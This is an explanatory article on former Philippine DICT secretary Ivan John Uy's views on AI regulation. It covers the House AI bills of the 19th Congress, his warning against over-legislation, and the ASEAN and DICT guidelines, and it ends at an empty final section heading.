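# Ivan John Uy on AI legislation in the Philippines

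## Uy's office and the AI bills before Congress

Ivan John Uy is a Filipino lawyer who headed the Department of Information and Communications Technology (DICT), the Philippine ministry for digital policy, from 30 June 2022 to March 2025. During his tenure, members of the Philippine House of Representatives filed a first group of bills to regulate artificial intelligence. As a cabinet member, Uy had no vote on them, but he spoke publicly about AI regulation. In January 2025, according to the Inquirer's *DICT chief* (2025), he warned that over-legislation could hold back innovation, and in the same remarks he asked for policies on safety and ethics. How far the warning applied to the bills depends on their contents, and how much it mattered in practice depends on a DICT secretary's influence over legislation.

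Uy came to the post from law and government computing. He took a law degree at the University of the Philippines in 1988, joined the Supreme Court as a legal researcher and later became its chief information officer. In 2010 President Benigno Aquino III made him chairman of the Commission on Information and Communications Technology, where he oversaw work on a national digital strategy for 2011 to 2016. The government dissolved the commission in 2011. Uy has also been corporate secretary of the Philippine Chamber of Commerce and Industry. President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. appointed him to the cabinet in 2022, and DICT confirmed his resignation on 6 March 2025, less than four months before the end of the 19th Congress (July 2022 to June 2025).

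### The powers of the department

The Congress of the Philippines created DICT through *Republic Act No. 10844* (2016). Section 5 makes the department the executive branch's main body for planning and promoting information and communications technology (ICT). Under section 6, it writes national policies and guidelines, helps other agencies draft guidelines for enforcing ICT laws, represents the country in international bodies on ICT matters, and works with other agencies to protect users' privacy and security. The act refers to "emerging technologies" but not to AI.

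The Act's opening declaration of policy calls for market-led growth of the ICT industry, but also for consumer protection, data privacy and oversight of the agencies that regulate the industry. These aims can conflict, so a DICT secretary who calls for balance is, to a fair extent, restating the duties of the office.

No section of the Act lets DICT license, inspect or fine AI developers. The secretary may issue rules needed to carry out the Act's objectives, but that power is a weak basis for a licensing scheme, and creating a new crime requires a new statute. The National Privacy Commission, the regulator whose work comes closest to AI, only coordinates policy with DICT and otherwise follows its own charter. DICT could therefore publish AI guidelines by itself, but new penalties for misusing AI would have to come from Congress or from an agency using powers Congress had already given it.

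Under section 8, the secretary advises the President on executive orders and on legislative proposals about ICT. House and Senate committees also ask departments for their views. At a House hearing in May 2024, several agencies supported a proposed AI regulator, according to ABS-CBN's *Govt agencies back creation of body to develop, regulate AI*. But a secretary cannot file, vote on or stop a bill, and only the President can veto one.

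### From committee to floor vote

After a member files a House bill, the House hears its title at first reading and refers it to a committee, which holds hearings and invites comment from agencies, companies and other interested groups. Where several bills cover the same subject, the committee can set up a technical working group, a smaller drafting body that merges them into one substitute bill. If the committee approves a bill, it reports it to the full House, which debates and amends it at second reading and takes a recorded final vote at third reading. The Senate must also pass the measure, and the two chambers must agree on one text before the President signs or vetoes it.

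The law that created DICT is an example of the last stages a bill goes through. The House passed its bill on 9 October 2015, the Senate adopted that text as an amendment to a Senate bill on 15 December, and Aquino signed it on 23 May 2016.

Each Congress lasts three years. A bill that has not passed by the end lapses, and its supporters must file it again in the next Congress, under a new number, and start from first reading. In the 15th Congress, for example, a committee approved the Philippine House of Representatives' *House Bill No. 4667* (2011), which would have created DICT, but the department was not created until five years later, through a different bill.

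The AI bills of Uy's time stalled early in the legislative process. Fulcrum's *Philippine AI Governance*, a commentary on a Singapore-based analysis site, counted at least six in the House, all still awaiting committee approval. They lapsed when the 19th Congress ended. Robert Ace Barbers, who had filed the earliest of the bills discussed here and was leaving the House, asked colleagues in the next Congress to revive it, according to the Inquirer's *Barbers pushes for AI-regulating gov't agency*. Keith Micah Tan refiled two AI bills of his own when the 20th Congress opened, according to Manila Bulletin's *Digital, health-centric bills fill Tan's legislative portfolio* (2025). By mid-2026, more than a year after Uy left office, a House technical working group had a single substitute bill that consolidated 26 bills, three resolutions and a speech, The Manila Times (2026) reported.

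### The law during Uy's tenure

The Philippines had no general AI law while Uy was secretary. Espinosa (2024) wrote in *AI regulation underway in Congress*, a lawyer's summary from September of that year, that there was no such law and that existing statutes did not cover the full range of AI uses. In a later round-up for Conventus Law, Rose Marie King-Dominguez of the law firm SyCipLaw listed the general laws that companies deploying AI still had to obey. The most important is probably the Data Privacy Act of 2012, which governs the processing of personal data, including by automated means. In 2024 the privacy commission issued an advisory on how the privacy rules apply to AI systems. Cybercrime and child-protection statutes cover some deepfakes (manipulated or AI-generated recordings and images that misrepresent a person), and the Labor Code and Civil Code contain general rules against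 discrimination and abuse of rights.

These laws apply to AI indirectly, through the data it uses or the harm someone does with it. A lender that scored applicants with AI had to answer to the privacy commission for how it handled their data, but no AI statute required it to have the scoring model licensed or independently tested.

The Department of Trade and Industry, a separate ministry from Uy's, issued a national AI roadmap in 2021 and a second edition in 2024 that took account of generative AI. The roadmaps cover infrastructure, workforce training, research and regulation. They set goals for government but place no legal duties on companies. The department also set up a centre for AI research. *Policy Note on Artificial Intelligence* (Uy, Libre and colleagues, 2025), written by staff at the national planning agency, lists fragmented governance among the barriers to benefiting from AI,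 along with weak infrastructure and a shortage of skills. Its lead author is Krystal Lyn Uy, not the DICT secretary. If the note is right, too little law can hold back innovation, just as too much law can.

### Five House bills

The table sets out the main House bills of the 19th Congress. Some details come from versions that House members filed in June 2025, after the originals had lapsed. These later texts are more detailed than press accounts of the originals but do not always match them, so the table marks each detail taken from a 2025 text.

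| Bill | Author and filing date | Body created | Main duties | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HB 7396, AI Development and Regulation Act | Robert Ace Barbers, 1 March 2023 | AI Development Authority (AIDA), under the Office of the President | National AI strategy, security standards, licensing and certification | Those in existing laws, plus administrative sanctions for failing to register (2025 text) |
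| HB 7913, AI Regulation Act | Keith Micah Tan, 2 May 2023 | Philippine Council on Artificial Intelligence | Guiding principles and an "AI Bill of Rights" | Six months to six years in prison for banned uses (2025 text) |
| HB 9448, Protection of Labor Against AI Automation Act | Juan Carlos "Arjo" Atayde, 7 November 2023 | None reported | Human oversight of hiring and dismissal, limits on replacing workers | None reported |
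| HB 10385, AI Regulation Act | Lani Mercado-Revilla, Bryan Revilla and Ramon Jolo Revilla III, 13 May 2024 | AI bureau inside DICT | National strategy, rules against job displacement, a roadmap within a year | None (2025 text) |
| HB 10567, Deepfake Accountability and Transparency Act | 1 July 2024; the Revillas filed the 2025 version | None | Clear labels on deepfakes | Fines of 2 to 5 million pesos; the 2025 text adds prison terms |

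The Barbers bill would have created the regulator with the widest reach. Its likely successor is Policy Observatory's *HB-00073* (2025), which Bernadette Barbers introduced. It is probably a close copy, since it repeats word for word the definition of AI that Espinosa quoted from the 2023 bill and gives AIDA the same mandate that Andrade quoted at the time in *Lawmaker seeks to regulate use of AI technologies*. Section 7 requires AI developers and deployers to register with AIDA and follow its rules. The definition of a developer covers "any person, entity, or organization" that develops AI technologies, with no threshold of size or risk, so on a literal reading a student who trains a small model would have to register. AIDA could presumably write exemptions, but the text does not require it to.

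The drafting is loose elsewhere too. The head of an ICT office in the science department would chair AIDA's board, and the head of the National Computer Center would also have a seat, but Republic Act 10844 abolished both offices in 2016. The head of a DICT bureau would be vice-chairman, and the DICT secretary would have no named seat.

Tan's bill is harder to reconstruct. Digital Policy Alert's *Introduced Artificial Intelligence (AI) Regulation Act (HB 7913) including AI authority governance* records the council the bill would have created. According to Fulcrum, the bill's rights included protection against algorithmic discrimination, privacy, and a remedy that includes opting out of AI systems. The fullest later version is Policy Observatory's *HB-00013* (2025), whose sponsors credit both Tan and Atayde with filing the bill in the 19th Congress. This version contains workplace rules much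 like those in Atayde's labour bill, so not all of its clauses were necessarily in HB 7913.

In that later version, the council is an advisory body under DICT, and a separate board chaired by the DICT secretary handles enforcement. The board could issue subpoenas, inspect AI companies and impose fines, but it would have to act unanimously, so each of its six members would have a veto. Prison terms apply to a short list of banned uses, including lethal autonomous weapons, harmful manipulation and "social scoring". The bill defines social scoring as rating a person's influence from their followers, friends and posts on social networks. Marketing agencies routinely do roughly this when they rank influencers. Under the bill, company officers could go to prison if the ranking was done with AI software, though it is doubtful that the drafters intended this.

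The Revillas' bill is the lightest of the three that create a public body. Digital Policy Alert's *Introduced Al Regulation Act (HB 10385)* describes a bureau that would write a national strategy, monitor compliance and make rules to prevent AI from displacing workers. The later text, Policy Observatory's *HB-00252* (2025), places the bureau inside DICT, gives DICT 90 days to write the implementing rules, and contains no penalty clause.

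Atayde's labour bill, by contrast, regulates one group of practices directly and spells out most of an employer's obligations. According to the Inquirer's *House bill seeks to regulate use of AI in workplace* (2023), employees could refuse an AI-driven evaluation and ask for another method. An employer could not use AI to replace workers unless it offered them equivalent jobs, with an exception for companies that cut staff because of substantial losses and obtain the labour department's approval. The newspaper's two accounts differ on hiring and firing. According to the 2023 report, the bill discourages using AI as the primary basis for such decisions, while according to the January 2025 report, it prohibits this. The clause quoted in 2023 provides that human judgment "shall always be a significant factor", which favours reading the bill as a prohibition.

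This bill drew the complaint about innovation most directly. Ortiz-Luis, of the employers' confederation Ecop, warned that such a law might discourage investment because companies want the freedom to choose between people and AI, the Inquirer reported. In an article on the UP College of Law website, Emerson Bañez, a law professor without the employers' stake in the bill, made a more specific criticism. The bill restricts automation as well as AI, and defines automation as the use of technology to perform tasks with minimal human intervention. Bañez pointed out that this definition covers factory robots and washing machines.

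The deepfake bill, HB 10567, is narrower still. It would require anyone who makes or distributes a deepfake for the internet to label it, and Espinosa reports fines of 2 to 5 million pesos for knowingly failing to do so. A refiled version with the same title has heavier penalties, and Policy Observatory's *HB-00250* (2025) lists prison terms of up to 20 years and fines of up to 10 million pesos for the worst offences. An earlier proposal, HB 9425 of October 2023, would instead have raised the penalties for existing crimes, such as cyber fraud, when the offender used a deepfake.

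A warning against over-legislation therefore applies differently to each bill. The danger in HB 7396 is its open-ended licensing power, because nobody could know how burdensome it would be until AIDA had written its rules. But the bill would also have AIDA fund research and offer incentives to developers, so it isn't purely restrictive. The effect of HB 10385 would have depended largely on DICT, Uy's own department, which would have decided how heavy the rules should be. HB 9448 puts its main restrictions in the statute, so only Congress could loosen them if they proved too broad. HB 10567 requires little of an honest developer beyond a label, and objections to it concern the size of the penalties and the risk to free expression more than lost innovation.

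## What Uy said about AI, innovation and over-legislation

Uy's warning about over-legislation came late in his time as secretary. For most of the two years before it, he spoke about AI in connection with jobs and online crime, and when he mentioned legislation, he asked for new laws.

### Jobs, deepfakes and a new law, 2023 and 2024

In March 2023 Uy urged Filipinos to embrace AI without losing their humanity, and said that call centre workers would have to move to higher-value work. In June he argued that people who knew how to use AI, rather than AI itself, would replace workers, according to Panay News' *DICT braces for AI boom, warns it may displace workers*. He said that some people would lose jobs and some of the unemployed would find work, so the country had to retrain its workforce. In the same remarks he called AI "emotionless" and indifferent to morality, and said that without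 proper government regulation "it could become dangerous, it could become destructive as it evolves".

He did not say what the regulation should contain. The Inquirer quoted the remark that November in its editorial *AI* (2023) and replied that it was more interested in his solutions. It complained that the AI bills in Congress had received "zero prodding from the executive branch". A week later, after President Marcos met technology companies and investors in San Francisco, Uy said that the Philippines, as a leading outsourcing country, had to build a workforce that could use AI and was alert to cybersecurity, according to RTVM (2023), the presidential broadcasting service.

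At a palace briefing in February 2024, a reporter asked Uy about fears that AI was getting out of control and that deepfakes would disrupt the next elections. According to the Presidential Communications Office's transcript, *Press Briefing of Ms. Daphne Oseña-Paez* (2024), he replied that people were already using deepfakes in elections around the world. He said that parody sites label their deepfakes with disclaimers and that DICT was seeking access to detection software. He described an arms race between criminals and defenders, and did not propose a law.

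Six months later, in a palace interview on 5 August 2024, Uy supported new legislation. The Presidential Communications Office's *Malacañang Insider hosted by Ms. Daphne Oseña-Paez* records the interview in full. The interviewer pointed out that the statute against online sexual abuse of children covers deepfakes of minors only. Uy said adults probably had no protection except defamation law, because courts read criminal statutes narrowly and in favour of the accused. Asked whether the country needed a new law, he answered, "I think so, we need a new law." He wanted one comprehensive statute on harmful online conduct, and cited Singapore as a model. He preferred this to separate acts for scams, misinformation and deepfakes because he thought the country already had too many laws to keep track of and enforce.

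He also wanted penalties for social media platforms that enable crimes, modelled on those banks face for facilitating money laundering. He cited a new Malaysian rule that requires platforms with more than eight million followers to obtain a licence. *DICT chief calls for ‘comprehensive’ law vs. cyber-related offenses* (Esguerra, 2024), the state news agency's report, led with his call for a single law.

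Uy was asking for a law on online harm, not a standalone AI law. It would cover a deepfake because someone had used it to deceive people, but it presumably wouldn't cover a bank's scoring model or an employer's hiring software. Still, Uy asked Congress for new offences and cited a licensing scheme as an example to learn from, so it is hard to describe him as an opponent of regulation.

Uy made his most dramatic remarks on 19 December 2024, at a DICT workshop on AI policy. They are known from a summary by Jocelle Batapa-Sigue, the DICT undersecretary whose office organised the event. Uy told the participants that current applications were the "tip of the iceberg" and mentioned a prediction that AI would surpass human intelligence within a decade, though it is unclear from the summary whether the prediction was his own. He compared AI to the discovery of fire and asked what would happen to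 humans, who owe their dominance to superior intelligence, once AI became more intelligent. He said the country had to develop its capacity to handle the technology "before the technology handles us" and, according to the summary, considered robust policies, guidelines and safeguards necessary.

### The forum of January 2025

On 29 January 2025, Uy spoke at the Kapihan sa Manila Bay, a breakfast forum in Manila. He spoke mainly about cyber threats and DICT's cybersecurity budget, according to The Manila Times (2025). AI regulation was a side topic, and his reported remarks on it are a few sentences long.

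According to the Inquirer, Uy said "legislation should strike a balance" because "over-legislation can stymie innovation". He said the country had to look at "how the rest of the world is addressing this", since AI was not an issue only in the Philippines. He did not want the government to regulate so much that it "destroys our opportunities to utilize this technology", but said it had to provide good governance policies to ensure safety and the ethical use of AI. He wanted people to use AI to build, not to destroy or spread misinformation or disinformation.

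The newspaper presented these remarks alongside the deepfake bill, HB 10567, and listed three other AI bills. Uy did not name any bill or clause in the remarks it quoted.

At the forum, Uy also voiced concern about harms already under way. He said DICT had people searching social media for deepfakes and other false content before the May elections so that it could act with the elections commission. He also commented on DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose new model had shaken technology shares that week. *DICT, DOST warn public vs AI chatbots* (Ronda, 2025) quotes him as calling it "disruptive and game changing" because it had shattered the belief that building such a model takes hundreds of millions of dollars. He advised people to be careful about what they tell any chatbot, because they cannot get the data back.

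Three weeks later, Batapa-Sigue repeated his caution against "over-regulation" while describing DICT's plan to lead the creation of AI standards and a regulatory framework (Ronda, 2025, *DICT leads creation of AI regulations*). The department, then, treated the warning as advice on how to write rules.

### The argument and its conclusion

Uy never set his reasoning out in steps. Put together from these statements, it runs roughly as follows:

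1. AI offers gains that the Philippines needs, above all in outsourcing and other work that AI is changing.
2. Rules that are too heavy would forfeit those gains.
3. Without any governance, AI could do serious harm.
4. AI is a worldwide issue, and other countries are already dealing with it.
5. So Congress should legislate with care and study what others do, and the government should still set policies for safety and ethics.

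The argument depends most on its second premise, which is also the least developed. If "too heavy" means heavy enough to forfeit the gains, the premise is true by definition and anyone in Congress could accept it. It becomes a substantive claim only when someone applies it to a particular rule and estimates the loss, and Uy did neither, at least in the reported remarks.

The fourth premise doesn't support light rules either. Uy's foreign examples in August, Malaysia's licences and Singapore's online harm law, were both stricter than what the Philippines had, so a legislator who followed his advice to look abroad could end up proposing a tougher bill.

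Uy said he feared that Filipinos would lose the chance to "utilize" AI. Most Philippine companies are likelier to use AI than to build large models, so his wording suggests that the rules to worry about are those that apply to employers, banks and outsourcing firms, such as the limits on automation in the labour bill.

Uy's warning supports only the claim that the country should not have an AI law that is too heavy, though people who quote it can easily turn it into a claim that there should be no AI law, or none yet. He said "legislation should strike a balance," which assumes there will be legislation, and he had called for regulation in 2023 and for a new law on online harm in 2024. He did not ask for a standalone AI law in these statements, and the "governance policies" he wanted in January could have been guidelines, but this does not mean he opposed such a law.

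Other people came closer to making the first two claims. Philippine telecoms executives disagreed over whether the government should legislate on AI at all, according to The Philippine Star's *Telcos split on need for AI rules*. Senator Grace Poe argued for delay in May 2025, saying Congress should not "just rush and pass a law" without proper consultation, CoinGeek reported. Uy did not ask Congress to wait in any of the statements above, so it would be wrong to attribute her position to him.

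Aileen Judan-Jiao, the head of IBM Philippines, made nearly the same argument as Uy. She told reporters that too much regulation would stop innovation and that consumers would lose out without protection, and concluded that the country needed rules but not "blanket regulations", according to GMA News' *Congress must push for balance in AI regulations, says IBM PH exec*. IBM sells AI and has an interest in narrow rules, but her objection to blanket regulations is still useful because legislators can check whether a bill covers all AI or only specified uses.

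### A label and a licence compared

An example with invented figures shows where the costs of different duties would come from. An imaginary company of five people in Cebu makes software that dubs training videos into Filipino languages and alters the speaker's lips to match. Each person costs 100,000 pesos a month, so the monthly payroll is 500,000.

The company would probably add an automatic label to its software to help its customers meet a disclosure duty like the one in HB 10567. If that takes one engineer two weeks, it costs about 50,000 pesos. The product doesn't need prior approval. The parody sites Uy mentioned in 2024 already add disclaimers, which suggests that the burden is small. It would grow if the law defined deepfakes broadly. Uy traced deepfakes back to film special effects, and studios would find it a nuisance to label every altered background.

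Now suppose the company needs a licence before it can sell anything. The application also takes one person two weeks, but the regulator needs six months to decide. If the company has no other income and keeps its staff, the wait costs 3 million pesos, and the total is about 60 times the cost of the label. If the regulator decides in a week, the wait costs about 125,000 pesos, and the total is about three and a half times the cost of the label. Nearly all the difference comes from the delay, which would recur if every major update needed new approval.

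So the burden of a licensing law depends on who must apply, how long a decision takes and which changes require a new license. HB 7396 would have left most of those details to AIDA. Delay was a realistic worry, since Uy said in August 2024 that seven people had left DICT's cybersecurity group for private employers who paid two or three times as much. DeepSeek adds to that worry, though Uy didn't make the connection. If building AI becomes cheaper, more small companies will try it, and they are the least able to pay staff through a long wait.

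Malaysia's scheme avoids this problem because its threshold of eight million would exempt the company in Cebu. Uy could therefore welcome licences for very large platforms and object to requiring one for every developer without contradicting himself.

A rule's burden also has to be weighed against the harm it prevents. A label does little against a swindler who ignores it, perhaps from another country, but a licence can stop a dangerous product before anyone uses it. For software that diagnoses patients, a six-month review might be well worth the delay. In his warning, Uy mentioned the innovation lost to heavy rules but not how much harm the rules would have to prevent to be justified.

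### Investors and unclear rules

Jose Miguelito Enriquez, a researcher at a Singapore university, argued that a lack of clear governance could itself hurt growth by driving foreign investors to other aspiring AI hubs with clearer and more comprehensive frameworks. Writing in Fulcrum a few weeks before the May 2025 elections, he noted that the government's first AI roadmap had already named regulatory uncertainty as an obstacle to the local industry. Rules issued by individual agencies, without a law or executive action behind them, could overlap and make the problem worse.

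The mechanism is plausible, because a company planning a ten-year investment has to guess what Congress will do and may prefer a country where the regulatory burden is already known. But Enriquez named no investor who had left for this reason, so his prediction is no better supported than Uy's.

Uy could answer this objection by pointing to his call for balanced legislation, since a short, clear law would satisfy both men. Following foreign models would also help, because international companies would already know the rules. The objection is much stronger against those who want to postpone a law, because a delay would leave companies guessing about the rules for longer.

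One weakness in Uy's position is that he warned about over-legislation without saying which clauses go too far, which gives companies little to plan on. His preference for one broad statute on online harm has a similar problem. He liked the "leeway" that a general offence provides, but giving prosecutors leeway leaves everyone else uncertain about what the law covers. GMA News reported that another bill of the period would have penalised anyone whose use of AI caused "unnecessary, unjustifiable, and indiscriminate" damage to people. A developer could hardly tell in advance what that covers.

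By 2026 Philippine officials were presenting regulation as good for business. Henry Aguda, a later DICT secretary, said that AI adoption slows without trust and that the country needs both innovation and protection, according to BusinessWorld's *AI adoption urgency rises as Philippines risks missing growth gains* (2026). Javier Miguel Benitez, who leads the House working group on AI, told a business summit that June, "We should not stifle innovation, but we regulate the risk", The Manila Times reported. Uy had made much the same argument for balance, but Aguda's point about trust adds to it. If Aguda is right, some rules increase the use of AI, and legislators who cut those rules to protect innovation will get less of it.

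### What the ten-year forecast implies

In December 2024, Uy relayed a prediction that AI will surpass human intelligence by about the end of 2034, which is hard to square with his caution in January. Only three full Congresses will sit before then. Congress took years to create DICT, and a new regulator would also need time to hire staff and write rules, so a lapsed bill would be a serious setback.

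One argument for waiting is that a statute describing the AI of 2025 in detail could be obsolete within a few years, and Congress is slow to amend its laws. Uy accepted a version of this argument in August 2024, when he agreed that a law against deepfakes might soon need a successor to cover whatever came next. This is a reason to keep technical detail out of the statute, but it doesn't justify delaying provisions that would date more slowly, such as who is responsible for harm and who may inspect a system.

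On balance, the forecast is a reason to act sooner. Congress can repeal a rule that proves too strict, though some business would be lost, while the harm from very capable AI without safeguards might be impossible to undo. The forecast is much less useful for deciding how strict the rules should be, and a Philippine statute would have little influence over systems that companies build abroad. The country can do more about its own capacity, which Uy asked for in December. People who can test AI systems would be useful under a light law or a strict one, and in February 2024 he had told reporters that the government's list of posts still included punch-card feeders but had no AI experts.

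## Guidelines and international frameworks

While the AI bills were in committee, Uy's department worked with voluntary guides, a draft circular and international declarations. None of these let DICT penalise a private company for how it used AI. The circular was the closest to a binding rule, but it applied to government offices and was still a draft when Uy resigned.

### The ASEAN Guide

The Philippines belongs to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), whose digital ministers endorsed the *ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* (ASEAN, 2024) at a meeting that ended on 2 February 2024, according to Fong's *From Paper to Practice* (2025). The guide is mainly for organisations that build or use AI commercially. It covers "traditional" AI, which predicts, recommends or decides, and largely leaves generative AI to a later text.

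The Guide has seven principles: transparency and explainability, fairness and equity, security and safety, human-centricity, privacy and data governance, accountability and integrity, and robustness and reliability. These are too broad to settle most questions by themselves, so most of the practical advice concerns procedure. The Guide advises a company to make a person or group, such as an ethics board, responsible for AI and to assess the risk of each system. The risk determines how closely people supervise the system. A person may make each decision with the system's advice, monitor the system and step in when needed, or let it run alone. The company should also check its data for bias and tell customers when it is using AI.

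Adoption of the Guide is voluntary, so ASEAN does not penalize companies that ignore it. Companies must still obey national law, and the Guide does not replace "any existing or upcoming laws". A government could therefore endorse the Guide and also pass an AI statute without contradiction.

The Guide is less useful to a legislator looking for a model. Fong (2024), a researcher at a Singapore institute, described it as more a practical guide for organisations than a policy playbook for governments. Its main recommendations to governments are to train workers, support start-ups, fund research, inform the public and promote tools that help businesses apply the Guide, and they do not include passing an AI law. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* predicted that the Guide's effect would depend on how closely member states drew on it in their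 own strategies.

The extension to generative AI followed in January 2025, the month of Uy's warning about over-legislation. In the *Expanded ASEAN Guide*, ASEAN (2025) addresses policymakers and deals with six risks:

- mistakes, and users' tendency to treat a system as human
- false answers and disinformation
- deepfakes, impersonation and fraud
- infringement of intellectual property
- loss of privacy and confidentiality
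- the spread of biases embedded in the system

The expanded guide makes recommendations in nine areas, including incident reporting, testing, security and content provenance (showing where a piece of content came from). The provenance recommendation has a similar purpose to the labels in the House deepfake bill, but it is not binding. The guide calls for a "pro-innovation" response and proportional measures, which is close to Uy's own position. It leaves the risks of highly advanced models for future consideration, whereas Uy had raised them at DICT's workshop a month earlier.

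### Rules for government offices

DICT's most concrete work on AI rules concerned the government's own use of AI. On 18 April 2024 it published draft principles and guidelines for ethical and trustworthy AI in government, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published DICT draft memorandum on the principles and guidelines* (2024). The draft covered the executive branch, state-owned corporations and local governments, and encouraged Congress and the courts to adopt the same principles. DICT prepared it with the Civil Service Commission, which oversees government personnel.

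Divina and Ipac explain in *Artificial intelligence and the law in the Philippines* that the draft required an office's use of AI to be justified, appropriate to the context and proportionate to a legitimate aim. The two lawyers trace it to the ASEAN Guide and to principles from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, and UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency. DICT also used World Health Organization guidance on AI in health and a UN General Assembly resolution, according to *The 4th USAID conference discussed approaches to AI governance*. In this case, the department looked abroad before it wrote rules, as Uy later recommended.

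The circular sets general principles, and each agency then writes its own policy on who approves a tool, what data staff may use and what limits apply to employees. An official opening the Civil Service Commission's *Public Consultation on the Proposed Principles and Guidelines* (2024) said that agencies should also set penalties for non-compliance. A clerk who pasted citizens' medical records into a public chatbot would thus answer to their own agency, which would have much less to enforce if it had never written a policy.

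DICT and the commission issued the final version, Joint Memorandum Circular No. 003, on 9 June 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *Philippines launches responsible AI governance framework* (2026). That was nearly 26 months after the draft and 15 months after Uy's resignation. The law firm notes that the circular also affects private suppliers, because agencies must ensure that outside providers meet the same standards. The principles may therefore appear in the contracts of companies that sell AI to ministries, though companies with only private customers can disregard them.

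### EUREKA

The department's framework for wider discussion was EUREKA, which stands for empowerment through education, universal access, responsible AI, ethical innovation, a knowledge-driven society and agile governance. Most of what is known about it comes from the website of its creator, Undersecretary Batapa-Sigue. In *Promoting Trust in Ethical Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), she wrote that she had introduced it in 2023 as an outline for discussing AI principles, policy and standards. According to Batapa-Sigue (2024), the first conference in a EUREKA policy series took place near Cebu City on 10 December 2024, with support from the British embassy.

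In her account of a February 2025 training course, Batapa-Sigue (2025) makes a larger claim for EUREKA, crediting it with establishing safeguards against misuse. But the themes she lists contain no duty that a company or an agency could breach. "Discussion outline" is more accurate, since EUREKA gave officials and business groups an agenda for meetings and there are no consequences for ignoring it.

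### Seoul, the safety summits and the Turing training

On 18 March 2024, Uy presented the Philippine position in Seoul at the ministerial conference of the third Summit for Democracy, which 28 countries attended. According to the Philippine Embassy in Seoul (2024), he said that for a democracy to innovate, "we must align emerging technologies such as AI with human values, ethics, and principles". He also spoke of training Filipinos to use AI and of working with international partners to limit its disruptive effects on the 2025 elections.

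In the speech, Uy presented ethics as a condition of innovation, while ten months later he presented heavy legislation as a threat to it. These positions are compatible, since someone can want ethical AI and still fear a clumsy statute. But in the embassy's account, Uy did not say whether law, guidelines or the companies themselves should bring about the alignment he wanted.

According to Batapa-Sigue, the Philippines also took part in the AI safety summits at Bletchley Park in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and Paris in 2025, and helped to define global safety frameworks. She was closely involved and is a good source on which meetings took place, but her claims of influence are harder to assess because she doesn't cite any passage in a summit text that changed at the Philippines' request.

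The International AI Safety Report of January 2025 surveys the risks of advanced AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the 96 experts who produced it, and DICT nominated Dominic Vincent Ligot, a Filipino data analyst, to the report's advisory panel. Batapa-Sigue says the Philippines contributed on three subjects: the effect of automation on jobs in developing economies, the gap in AI research between rich and poor countries, and fake content. She calls DICT's role "key", which seems overstated for one nominee among so many experts. A report of this kind can inform a law but imposes no legal duties.

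From 18 to 21 February 2025, the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, trained Philippine officials, academics and industry representatives in Manila. The course covered risk management, accountability and data protection law, and drew on the European Union's AI Act and the ASEAN Guide. Participants were to produce preliminary action plans, and the institute offered up to 20 working hours of advice afterwards. One stated aim was to help them draft governance and regulation papers. The training did a little to address the shortage of AI experts in government that Uy had complained of a year earlier.

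DICT confirmed Uy's resignation about two weeks after the course ended, so some of the work that Batapa-Sigue places under his leadership happened after he left. The clearest example is a meeting of 43 representatives on AI governance, which she dates to 10 April 2025. They agreed to form working groups, draft a policy framework by mid-year and test guidelines by the end of the year. That plan should be credited to his successors, even if it grew out of work begun under him.

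In his reported remarks, Uy never said that guidelines or international frameworks should replace a national law. He seems to have thought they should only inform one, though he did not say so outright. His January 2025 advice to look at the rest of the world was about how to balance legislation. According to Batapa-Sigue, his department also sent Congress formal positions on AI bills, which suggests it did not think the ASEAN Guide was enough.

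### Romualdez's proposal in Davos

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024, Martin Romualdez, then speaker of the House, said that the Philippines would present ASEAN with a legal framework for AI when it chaired the bloc in 2026. The framework would be based on the country's own draft legislation, according to Reuters' *Philippines to propose ASEAN AI regulatory framework, house speaker says* (2024). Romualdez called it a "gift" to ASEAN and said that generative AI had put the Philippine outsourcing industry "under severe threat".

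Looking abroad first lets foreign experience shape the Philippine bill, whereas Romualdez's plan was for the bill to shape the rules of neighbouring countries. A country that writes the first draft can protect what matters most to it, in this case outsourcing jobs, and its companies would not have to adjust to another country's rules later. But its neighbours can also copy its mistakes. The Barbers bill, the most ambitious draft before the House at the time, would have made every AI developer register regardless of size.

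The plan also required Congress to move quickly and ASEAN to want binding rules. Reuters noted that ASEAN members had very different laws on censorship, intellectual property and the internet, and that the bloc had so far taken a business-friendly approach. ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed the voluntary Guide about two weeks after Romualdez spoke. When the Philippines took the ASEAN chair for 2026, its own AI bills were still before Congress, so it had no statute to offer as a model.

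### Speed, borders and remedies

Guidelines have advantages over statutes because officials can revise them without a vote in Congress, and companies that work in several countries can follow one set of practices. ASEAN took less than a year to add generative AI to its Guide. Its *Responsible AI Roadmap* for 2025 to 2030, which a contractor prepared with American aid money, also supports a flexible approach. Drawing on discussions with experts in the region, the Roadmap concludes that "top-down, normative approaches seldom deliver results" because members differ so much in money, institutions and political priorities.

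Issuing guidelines is not necessarily faster than passing a law. The circular on government AI took more than two years to finish, although it needed no vote in Congress. Guidelines take longer when several agencies have to agree on the text than when one body controls it, and several Philippine departments are involved in AI policy.

The more serious weakness appears when AI harms someone. Suppose a city buys software to rank applicants for housing aid, and it wrongly puts a family near the bottom of the list. Under DICT's draft, the city should have asked whether using AI for this was justified, appropriate and proportionate. If an official skipped that step, the city might discipline them under its own AI policy, but the penalty wouldn't reverse the decision or compensate the family.

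To get either, the family would need to rely on another law, most likely the Data Privacy Act. In a December 2024 advisory, the privacy commission told organisations to let people contest automated decisions that pose a "significant risk" to their rights and freedoms. Divina and Ipac observe that this is narrower than the commission's earlier wording, which covered decisions that significantly affect a person. The advisory is only guidance, though the act has legal force. Even so, a complaint under the act would depend more on how the city handled data than on the quality of the software.

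Guidelines can gain some legal force indirectly. A government contract can require a supplier to follow them, and a court might treat them as evidence of what a careful company does. But an injured person has no control over the contract's terms, and would have to sue under another law before a court could consider the guidelines.

### ASEAN's position by late 2026

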